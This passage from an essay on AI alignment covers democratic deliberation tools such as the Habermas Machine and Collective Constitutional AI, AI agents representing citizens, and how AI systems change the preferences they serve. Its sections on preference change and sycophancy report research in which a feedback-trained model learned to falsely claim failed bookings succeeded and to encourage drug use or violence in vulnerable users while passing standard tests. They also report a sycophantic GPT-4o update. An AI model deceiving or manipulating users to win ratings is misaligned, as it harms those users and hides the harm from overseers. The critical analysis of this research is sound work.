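Open meetings also give some people more influence than others. Enríquez and colleagues note that town halls favour those with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and people who aren't native speakers. Random sampling and active moderators help with this but keep the event small, and a deliberative poll rarely involves more than a few hundred people. Neither measure affects the power people hold outside the meeting. The blog post *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) gives the example of firms that can cheaply move their investment elsewhere and so are unlikely to accept the constraints of a reasoned discussion about labour standards. Elster argues that a little discussion may be worse than none if it persuades only some people to pursue the common good.

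Even a fair discussion among equals will often end in disagreement, because time runs out or because people hold values that no argument can reconcile. Gutmann and Thompson think discussion is still worthwhile, since people who lose a vote may accept the result more readily if others have taken their reasons seriously and they can reopen the question later. But the group still needs a voting rule, and proposals to align AI systems with considered preferences also need a rule for combining them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful AI systems to follow the deliberate judgments of all human beings, but leave open how to combine those judgments when people disagree.

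## AI systems that combine deliberation, voting and learned rewards

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. It combines people's judgments through an election in which a model predicts most of the votes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after Habermas because of his idea that free discussion leads to agreement, although its participants never talk to one another.

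### Inside the Habermas Machine

A group of about five people is given a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. A language model then writes 16 candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank them. Unlike standard RLHF, which gives each output a single score for everybody, this model scores each statement separately for each person, which preserves their disagreements until the vote.

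The system uses the Schulze rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, to pick a statement from the predicted rankings. It repeats these steps to produce four drafts, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). The participants themselves then rank the four drafts, and the same rule is used to pick a winner. Each participant writes a critique of the winning draft, the system produces revised drafts, and the group votes again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

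| Step | Who supplies it | What sort of preference it is |
|---|---|---|
| Written opinion | The person | An elicited preference, with reasons |
| Ranking of 16 candidates | A model | A guess at the preference she would express if asked |
| Ranking of four drafts | The person | An elicited preference between texts, which the voting rule takes as given |
| Critique | The person | Reasons, which affect the next drafts but don't count as votes |
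| Position on the policy afterwards | The person | The closest thing here to a considered preference |

A person may rank a draft statement first without having changed her mind about an issue such as the voting age. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, so they measured endorsement and changes of view separately.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage was modest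 and the mediators were amateurs. The comparison also covers only first drafts, because the human mediators received no critiques.

Between 64% and 68% of people preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one. In a separate test, groups ranked revisions higher when the system was given their critiques than when it wasn't, so the preference didn't come only from the extra effort people had put in.

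The researchers measured changes of view by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation. One person changing sides moves the score of a five-person group by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such change in every five discussions. The score didn't change among people who read and rated one another's opinions without mediation.

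The effect also appeared among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine issues over three weeks. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

### Whether the participants deliberated

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that these results don't show that people reasoned together. Rankings of drafts would look the same whether participants had worked through their differences or the system had merely found wording that everyone could accept.

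Flechtner recommends a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index. People rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options before and after a discussion. The index compares how much each pair of people agree about the considerations with how much they agree about the policies. If Ana and Ben give the same weight to privacy, cost and accuracy but rank the policies in opposite orders, the index falls. Two people who disagree about both don't lower it. A rise after the discussion therefore suggests that people's policy preferences fit their reasons better, whether or not they agree with each other.

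Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer in the group that only read opinions, where contact with other views was not enough to move people. But a participant who moves towards a well-written compromise may have found a good reason in it or may be going along with what looks like the group's view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay about the system, points out that private mediation reduces social pressure, which ought to make conformity less likely, but acknowledges that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy.

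According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, and several critics hold that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. Participants in the Habermas Machine can do this to some extent by writing critiques, but they can't see the rankings that the model predicted for them.

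AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing, one of which was AI-guided reflection. Discussion brought the most extreme opinions in a group closer together in all three conditions, and the most after AI-guided reflection (by 0.56 on the study's scale, against 0.45 and 0.37). Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three, which is some evidence that the AI wasn't steering people, but convergence alone doesn't show that they reasoned well.

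### From public votes to training text

Collective Constitutional AI used public input to train a model, whereas the Habermas Machine produces a statement for people to read. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, users can agree, disagree or pass. Polis groups people who vote alike and identifies statements likely to win approval in every group.

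The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unusable entries, and kept statements with enough support across the two opinion groups that emerged. They reworded these statements as instructions for comparing replies. For example, a statement that AI should not be racist or sexist became an instruction to choose the less racist or sexist reply. As usual in constitutional AI, a language model then used the instructions to label pairs of replies for training.

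The public voted on their preferences about principles, and an AI model then used those principles to produce preferences between replies. People who voted for impartiality, for example, did not have to judge which of two answers about abortion was more impartial.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. These tests show that the public's principles changed the model, but they don't establish whether it applies them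 as the voters intended.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The rankings were advisory, since OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

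Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish deciding which norms a system should follow from building those norms into it. RLHF and constitutional AI are methods for building norms in. Either can be used with norms chosen by the public, by philosophers or by a company's staff, so the method doesn't by itself make the result democratic.

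### Common ground among unlimited statements

Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to produce a short list of statements that represents a divided population. The model can keep writing new statements, whereas Polis can only select from those people have submitted.

Suppose a system must choose five statements to represent 100 people, so each statement should represent 20. Participants answer a survey, write their opinions and rate some example statements. A language model uses this information to predict how each person would rate new statements. Another model searches for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible. The system adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people predicted to rate it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

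The method guarantees a form of proportional representation. No 20 people can all rate some other statement, say, 4 or more while each is matched with a statement she rates below 4. The guarantee assumes that the models search well and predict ratings correctly. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full method, so the guarantee is the main argument for the added complexity.

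Chooi and colleagues instead look for a single statement, and want to protect minorities from the statements they most dislike. They criticise the Habermas Machine's use of the Schulze rule because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than minorities' average 29% share of each group, but this average result doesn't guarantee the same for any particular group.

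Their alternative is the proportional veto core. It starts from a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and measures any set of statements by how often the source would produce one of them. A coalition of voters blocks statement a if there is a set of statements that every member prefers to a, and

share of statements in the set > 1 − coalition's share of voters + ε

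The core contains every statement that no coalition blocks. When the tolerance ε is 0, a coalition of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it.

Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Of 100 voters, 51 slightly prefer the insult and like all the neutral summaries equally. The Schulze rule selects the insult, however many neutral versions there are. The veto rule lets the other 49 voters block the insult, because they prefer 99% of the statements to it and need only 51%.

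If 100 voters take turns striking out their least favourite statements, each removing slightly less than 1% of the total, a share of at least ε remains. Chooi and colleagues prove that every remaining statement lies in the core. In practice, organisers can sample some statements and voters and ask each voter for her least favourite. The number of statements and questions needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. It grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many, and no method can do better in the worst case.

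The outcome depends heavily on where the statements come from. If 40% of a model's statements insulted a group that made up 30% of voters, the group could no longer block all of them. The choice of model and prompt therefore partly decides the result, as a voting rule does. Chooi and colleagues also tested methods on preferences simulated by ChatGPT and found that the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would block. Language models wrote good compromises, but did much worse when poorly matched to the population.

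| Method | What people are asked for | What a model predicts for them | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, critiques, rankings of a few drafts | Rankings of many more candidates | Exact copies of a draft don't split the vote |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles, and votes on other people's | Which reply best fits each principle | Nothing about how the model behaves |
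| Generative social choice | Opinions and sample ratings | Ratings of new statements | A statement for every large enough like-minded group, if the predictions are right |
| Proportional veto core | Their least favourite of several statements, or choices between pairs | Nothing, if people answer for themselves | No coalition can block the result, within the tolerance |

### Agents that take people's place

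All of these methods still need people to answer questions about each issue. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) proposed that AI agents could do much of this work for them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had an agent interview a person about her views and then argue on her behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. Another agent drafted the policy and revised it after each contribution.

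In early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed so quickly on a written policy that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then gave them the harder task of dividing a fixed budget among four priorities.

In the main study, 746 Americans tried three procedures in random order: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent instead, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

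Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire given after each procedure. The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison of all three procedures and 40% for ratings collected during them. People preferred agents to the single AI on every measure, but the size of the benefit depends on the measure.

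The other four members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, even when participants spoke for themselves. The study therefore shows how people feel about being represented by an agent, but not whether agents would lead a group of real people to the decision they would have reached together. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly between joining it themselves and sending an agent.

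The agents' influence also depended on how they argued. In 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people, the researchers measured how much each person's preferred budget overlapped with the final one. For example, if a person wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose equal shares, the overlap was 80%. The overlap was greater for people who told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. It was also greater when the agent spoke later or was based on Claude Opus 5. Unlike a vote in which every ballot counts equally, a negotiation between agents can reward people who write better instructions or have access to a better model. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

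Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied AI agents on a public website where agents can join debates without first telling their users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct what an agent had written for them, but only 8 of 91 did. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the text, but some may never have read it.

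Flechtner found a similar lack of variety in 1,320 simulated discussions. Groups of five AI agents were as polite and well-reasoned as human groups, but they started with about a third of the diversity in human citizens' assemblies. Their gain on the Deliberative Reason Index was 0.03 at best, compared with 0.10 for people. The low diversity is unsurprising, because most groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness in their output. In a more informative pilot of 60 discussions, the agents received profiles based on real people's answers, which made the groups more diverse than human ones. The agents came to agree more about considerations, but their policy preferences, unlike people's, didn't move closer together. The pilot was small, and models newer than the late-2025 ones it used may behave differently.

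### The authority of a predicted preference

Predictions do little harm when they only narrow the options. The Habermas Machine's predicted rankings decide which drafts people see, but people choose the winner and can object to it. If the predictions are poor, the group gets worse drafts to choose from. The model still has some power over the result, because nobody can vote for a draft it has eliminated.

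When predictions replace votes, errors can change the outcome. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh, a platform that infers how participants would vote on statements they haven't seen, predicts 75% to 80% of these votes correctly. Suppose 52 of 100 people support a principle. If a model wrongly predicts the votes of 20% of people on each side, it counts about 51 supporters, still a majority. But just three errors, all among supporters, would reduce the count to 49 and defeat the principle. "Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?" warns that models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so one-sided errors are plausible.

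Better models would reduce these errors, but even a perfect prediction of what someone thinks now could differ from what she would conclude after a discussion. In the Australian deliberative poll, for example, the most popular option changed over the weekend. Agents that accurately represented everyone's opening views would have backed the wrong option, judged by considered preferences. An agent could try to predict the later view instead, but the only direct way to check that prediction is to hold the discussion.

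Some of the 746 participants changed their own views. Their budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. The study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so ordinary inconsistency may account for part of both figures. Low and colleagues face a related problem, because an edit to an opinion on their website doesn't show whether the user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind.

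A lawyer can bind her client without predicting every choice he would make, because he hired her, can give her instructions and can dismiss her. An agent could have authority for the same reason. This would be a better basis for authority than accuracy, but it requires people to know what their agents are doing and to be able to stop them in time. A weekly email that few people act on is weak supervision for a binding decision, though it may be enough for a consultation. Revel and Pénigaud make roughly the same distinction. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people understand one another, but not to make binding decisions.

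### Better results or standing to decide

Whether a consultation is enough depends on why the public should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum compare letting affected people choose an AI system's norms with leaving the choice to ethics experts.

One argument for public input is that it leads to better norms. People may know what is good for them, and by Condorcet's jury theorem, large groups have an advantage on questions with a right answer. Steingrüber and Baum reply that experts can form a jury too. They add that many supporters of public input start from doubts about whether moral questions have a single right answer, which the theorem assumes. If only the results matter, an accurate agent is as good as the person it represents.

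The other argument is that nobody may impose contested norms on people without giving them a say. Steingrüber and Baum think its most promising version concerns coercion. They say its supporters have to show that an AI system's norms can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts have no other way to avoid it.

Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. It doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by ensuring that people can always choose between systems with different norms. This reply is strong for personal assistants but weaker for a system that a government uses to assess benefit claims, because the claimant can't take her claim elsewhere. It also doesn't help someone who has been harmed by another person's chatbot.

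Democratic procedures also need justification, because somebody has to choose the voting rule and the terms of discussion before anyone can vote, and people may reasonably reject those choices. The norms everyone accepts may also give too little guidance to regulate an AI system, and adding others brings back the problem of imposing norms. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public input may work best, along with safeguards against a market in which every system has the same norms.

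The experiments provide little evidence for either argument. A 56% preference for a machine's statements doesn't show that the resulting policies would be better, and a high fairness rating from 746 people doesn't give the millions who would live under the policy a say in it. Collective Constitutional AI comes closer to giving people a say because their votes helped determine what a model learned, but the organisers chose the participants, the filters and the threshold for consensus, and people outside the United States had no vote.

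## When an AI system changes the preferences it is meant to satisfy

Some people who used the Habermas Machine changed their minds about the policy they were discussing, and its designers measured how much. Other AI systems may change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Training can encourage this, because a system scored on a person's satisfaction can raise its score either by serving her better or by making her easier to please.

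*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because this works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel content. The assistant would have done well by her final preferences, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

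### A reward that depends on the person's state

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a situation s, takes an action a, reaches a new situation s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change her as well as the situation:

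chance of reaching s′ and θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same event can therefore have a different value under each θ. If one plan is best under every θ the person could reach, the system can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which θ to use to evaluate the plans.

Suppose a video app picks one video for Ana on each of two evenings. She starts out preferring comedies, but the first video can change how much she values each kind:

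| Ana's tastes | Comedy | Chess lesson | Conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, or after a comedy | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| After a chess lesson | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| After a conspiracy video | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The app could score both evenings by her initial tastes, each evening by her tastes at the time, or both by the tastes she ends up with. Two chess lessons, for example, would get 3 + 3, 3 + 8 or 8 + 8, respectively.

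| Plan | Initial tastes | Tastes at the time | Final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two comedies | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Two chess lessons | 6 | **11** | 16 |
| Two conspiracy videos | 0 | 9 | **18** |

A different plan scores highest on each objective, and no mixed plan scores higher than the winner in any column. If chess looks like the sensible compromise, that is because of the labels. If we swapped "chess lesson" and "conspiracy video" throughout, conspiracy videos would win in the middle column. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a new story can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister without changing any of the numbers.

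They compare eight objectives. The next table applies them to Ana, assuming that without the app she would watch comedies and keep her tastes.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Choice for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana at the start | Comedies | Can lock in old preferences |
| Real-time reward | Ana at each moment | Chess | Favours changing her when later gains cover the cost |
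| Final reward | Ana at the end | Conspiracy videos | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Natural shifts | Ana as she would have become without the app | Comedies | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time | Ana at each moment, if the app leaves her development alone | Comedies | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | Ana now, ignoring later steps | Comedies | Can't plan, and can still influence her |
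| Privileged | A version of Ana the designer selects | Depends on the designer | Requires a moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana she could become, none of whom may do worse than without the app | Comedies | Often permits only inaction |

Five of the eight choose comedies, which keeps Ana from conspiracy videos but also means she never learns chess. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, rejects chess because the Ana who prefers comedies would lose 4 points by her own rating.

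A system that relies on people's initial preferences can still influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. If Ana had started out as a conspiracy enthusiast, a system with the same objective would keep her one and draw her back if she began to lose interest.

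Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With real-time reward, the app would choose a comedy for a single evening and chess for two. From five evenings on, it would choose conspiracy videos, because the bad first evening matters less in a longer plan. Over five evenings they score 36, against 35 for chess. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If her average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a long enough plan will always include the change. Short plans favour clickbait, which brings reward immediately and loses the viewer's trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

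Existing systems roughly match some of these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses real-time reward, because each click expresses the user's tastes at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, because an annotator judges a reply after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

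### Flattery that earns good ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. It can please people without changing what they want, since many already like agreement. But it can also change their beliefs, which partly determine their preferences.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. A small model was trained with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the model learned to identify them from hints about their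 character and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests were about the same as before training.

The experiment shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. It can't show how common users with such weaknesses are, because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users' instructions.

A real case followed a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Before the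 launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

Later measurements suggest that the problem extended beyond one update. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that when users stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) cautions that such gaps may partly reflect differences between human and AI judgment other than sycophancy.

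The evidence about effects on users comes from experiments. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) described one in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would therefore reward the model that left people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

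Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained on a broader standard than raw approval, using 360 prompts designed to invite replies that carry these risks. Selecting for high scores made such replies neither much more nor much less common. The broader standard therefore seems to remove some of the incentive for these replies, although this reward model didn't discourage them.

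### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that AI can change what people want, as well as what they believe. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions behaved as if seeking a relationship, with humour, personal disclosures and apparent emotion, while others were cool and formal.

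At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used these versions finished the month with a 5.8-point stronger wish for future AI companionship, and felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the type of model made no clear difference to that wish a month later. A month with the relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

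Because people were assigned to versions at random, this is good evidence that the model's manner affected what they wanted. But the 5.8-point gap is between warm and cool versions, so some of it may come from cool versions putting people off. The researchers also set the warmth themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training on ratings would produce it. It does show why that might happen, since a developer who collected ratings only after the first session would overestimate how much people would go on enjoying a warm model.

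### Sour grapes

People's preferences can also adjust to what is available. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster contrasted the fox of the fable, whose preferences change without his noticing, with someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what she can have.

Sen argued that people who have long lived in poverty may learn to ask for little and take pleasure in small comforts, so a measure of satisfied desires will make their lives look better than they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women at an Indian brick kiln who were paid less than the men and accepted this as normal. She concluded that a just society should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as health and bodily safety, whether or not people have learned to demand them.

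Some adaptive preferences should not be dismissed. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming isn't deceiving herself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many such preferences are rational, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them.

An AI system can also produce sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't get. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data of a booking assistant. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A user who gave up the trip would not complain, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would think the problem was solved.

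### Telling learning from manipulation

A good teacher and a manipulator both leave people wanting different things, so the size of a change can't distinguish them. One test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Ana would be glad of the chess lessons, but she would be just as glad of the conspiracy videos, because she would judge them by the tastes they gave her. In real ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief received more thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it, received fewer. The classifiers treated regret as a sign of the second kind of case, so some of the difference comes from how the cases were identified. Endorsement afterwards can therefore reveal a mistake that the person recognises,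 but not one that has changed how she judges.

Endorsement beforehand avoids that problem, because Ana would have refused the conspiracy videos. But she might also have refused chess if the app had asked only what she would enjoy that evening. A better question is whether she would like to become someone who enjoys chess. The framework of Carroll and colleagues can't express her answer directly, because its rewards apply to events and not to changes in the reward function itself. Even with the better question, people can't give informed consent to interests they can't yet imagine, and a promise made in advance can bind someone who later has good reason to change her mind.

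A third approach is to judge the change by how it came about. The test is whether the person received accurate information, could examine the reasons and could stop, and whether the influence would still work if she understood it. Deliberative democrats use a similar test when they welcome changes that result from public reasoning. Researchers can apply part of the test to a transcript. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider their point of view. The test is less helpful when the influence comes from warmth or humour, because these are neither reasons nor lies.

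Judging a preference change by the process that produced it is still the best default, because it doesn't give the final word to either the earlier or the later self. The other two tests are useful checks. If Ana refused the change in advance or regrets it afterwards, it needs a closer look even if everything the app told her was true.

### Governing the path of change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran combine all three kinds of test in *Constructive Alignment*. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, but only within five limits on how it changes her. They divide her preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

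| Limit | What it requires | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the layers | What each layer favours in each situation |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end | What she would change, looking back |
| Bounded influence | No large or sudden shift away from a baseline | Her preferences, and how they would have developed under the baseline |
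| Epistemic integrity | No growth in the factual errors behind her preferences | Her beliefs, and the evidence on each one |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when her preferences are unclear | How uncertain the estimates are, and how much control she has over her future |

Bounded influence has the most explicit formula. If θ_t stands for her expected preferences at time t and d for the distance between two sets of preferences, then

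sum over t of d(θ_t with the system, θ_t under the baseline) ≤ B

and no single step may exceed a smaller limit. In Ana's case, we can take d to be the total change in her three scores. Chess moves her by 6 points (1 + 5 + 0) and conspiracy videos by 16 (4 + 3 + 9), so a limit of 10 allows chess and forbids conspiracy videos. With the labels swapped, it would do the opposite. Epistemic integrity would then still rule out the conspiracy videos, provided that they made her beliefs less accurate. This is a real advantage over the eight objectives, none of which separates a change based on error from one based on learning.

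The limits are weaker when no factual error is involved. A system could satisfy inner coherence by persuading Ana to give up her bedtime instead of the late-night videos. Reflective endorsement relies on her final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward, though here it is one of several conditions and not the goal.

Measuring shifts in preferences would be hard but possible. The trial by Kirk and colleagues estimated one such shift, 5.8 points relative to a cool and formal model. The warm versions would exceed a limit of 5 points but not a limit of 10, and Kanwal and Tran specify neither the limit nor the baseline. A trial average can also hide large changes in a few people. If a system moved 2% of its users by 50 points and nobody else, the average shift would be only 1 point. To detect this, developers would have to follow individuals over time, which means collecting intimate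 data about what people believe and want.

The main objection is that this gives designers authority over what people come to want. In the proposal, designers and institutions control how the system presents information and frames options. Someone must also define the layers, choose the baseline and decide which beliefs are errors. Kanwal and Tran go further by accepting that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Nussbaum would probably agree about the brick kiln, but a company that could decide whose preferences need correcting would have a power that few users knowingly gave it.

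Kanwal and Tran reply in effect that the power already exists, because any system that structures people's choices will influence them, and that stating the assumptions opens them to scrutiny. That is a good argument for requiring accurate information and limiting influence, which restrict what a designer may do, but a poor one for letting designers correct people's preferences, because the fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't establish who may direct it. A user could reasonably ask for such help, as Alice did with her diet. Without such a request, a developer would need some other authority to intervene, and the framework doesn't provide one.

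## One set of ratings under four definitions

A developer who avoids influencing people still has to decide what their answers mean, and that decision alone can change which reply a model learns to give. Suppose a tenant asks a city's chatbot whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating. Reply A gives step-by-step instructions for paying the rent into an escrow account, which a third party holds until the dispute ends. Reply B explains the general rule and its main risks. Reply C gives only the phone number of a free legal advice service. Thirteen people rank the replies:

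| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 7 | C | B | A |

### Four answers from thirteen people

A social choice theorist who takes these rankings as given and holds head-to-head majority votes will choose C, which beats each rival by 7 to 6.

A developer who pools all the comparisons and fits one reward model will choose B, because such a model ranks replies by their Borda scores. A reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second, so A scores 10, B scores 15 and C scores 14. The model's fitted score for B is about 0.1 higher than its score for C, so it predicts that 53% of people prefer B to C, although only 46% do.

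A behavioural economist might ask everyone to rank the replies again a week later. Suppose six of the seven people who favour C change their order. If she excludes those six as unreliable, seven people remain, and A wins with 10 points against 9 for B and 2 for C. A now wins the head-to-head votes too.

A deliberative democrat would ask the thirteen to talk first. Suppose one of the seven explains that a tenant who gets a step wrong may be evicted, and one of the four answers that the advice service takes weeks to call back. They then draft a new reply, D, which tells the tenant what she can safely do today and warns her to get advice before she holds back any rent. If nine people rank D first and the other four rank it second, D wins under either voting rule.

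These numbers were chosen to make the methods disagree, so they are not evidence of how often methods disagree in practice. If just one of the seven moved B from second place to first, majority voting and pooled reward learning would both choose B.

### Who loses a vote

Seven of the thirteen people put C first, but only one of the seven who remain after the filter does. Suppose the six who failed the retest put C first both times and only swapped A and B. Their preference for C is then as steady as anyone's, and the majority for C doesn't depend on how they rank A and B, but a filter that compares whole rankings still drops them. If the researcher instead averaged the two rounds, C would win with 14 points, against 13 for A and 12 for B.

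Real filters can also remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters that use raters' answers to identify those who are careless or dishonest. Other checks had already identified these raters in the two datasets used: 19 of 123 people who rated harmful language, and 40 of 207 crowd workers who answered questions about their work. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the rest. On the workers' survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two filters helped slightly, and worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters.

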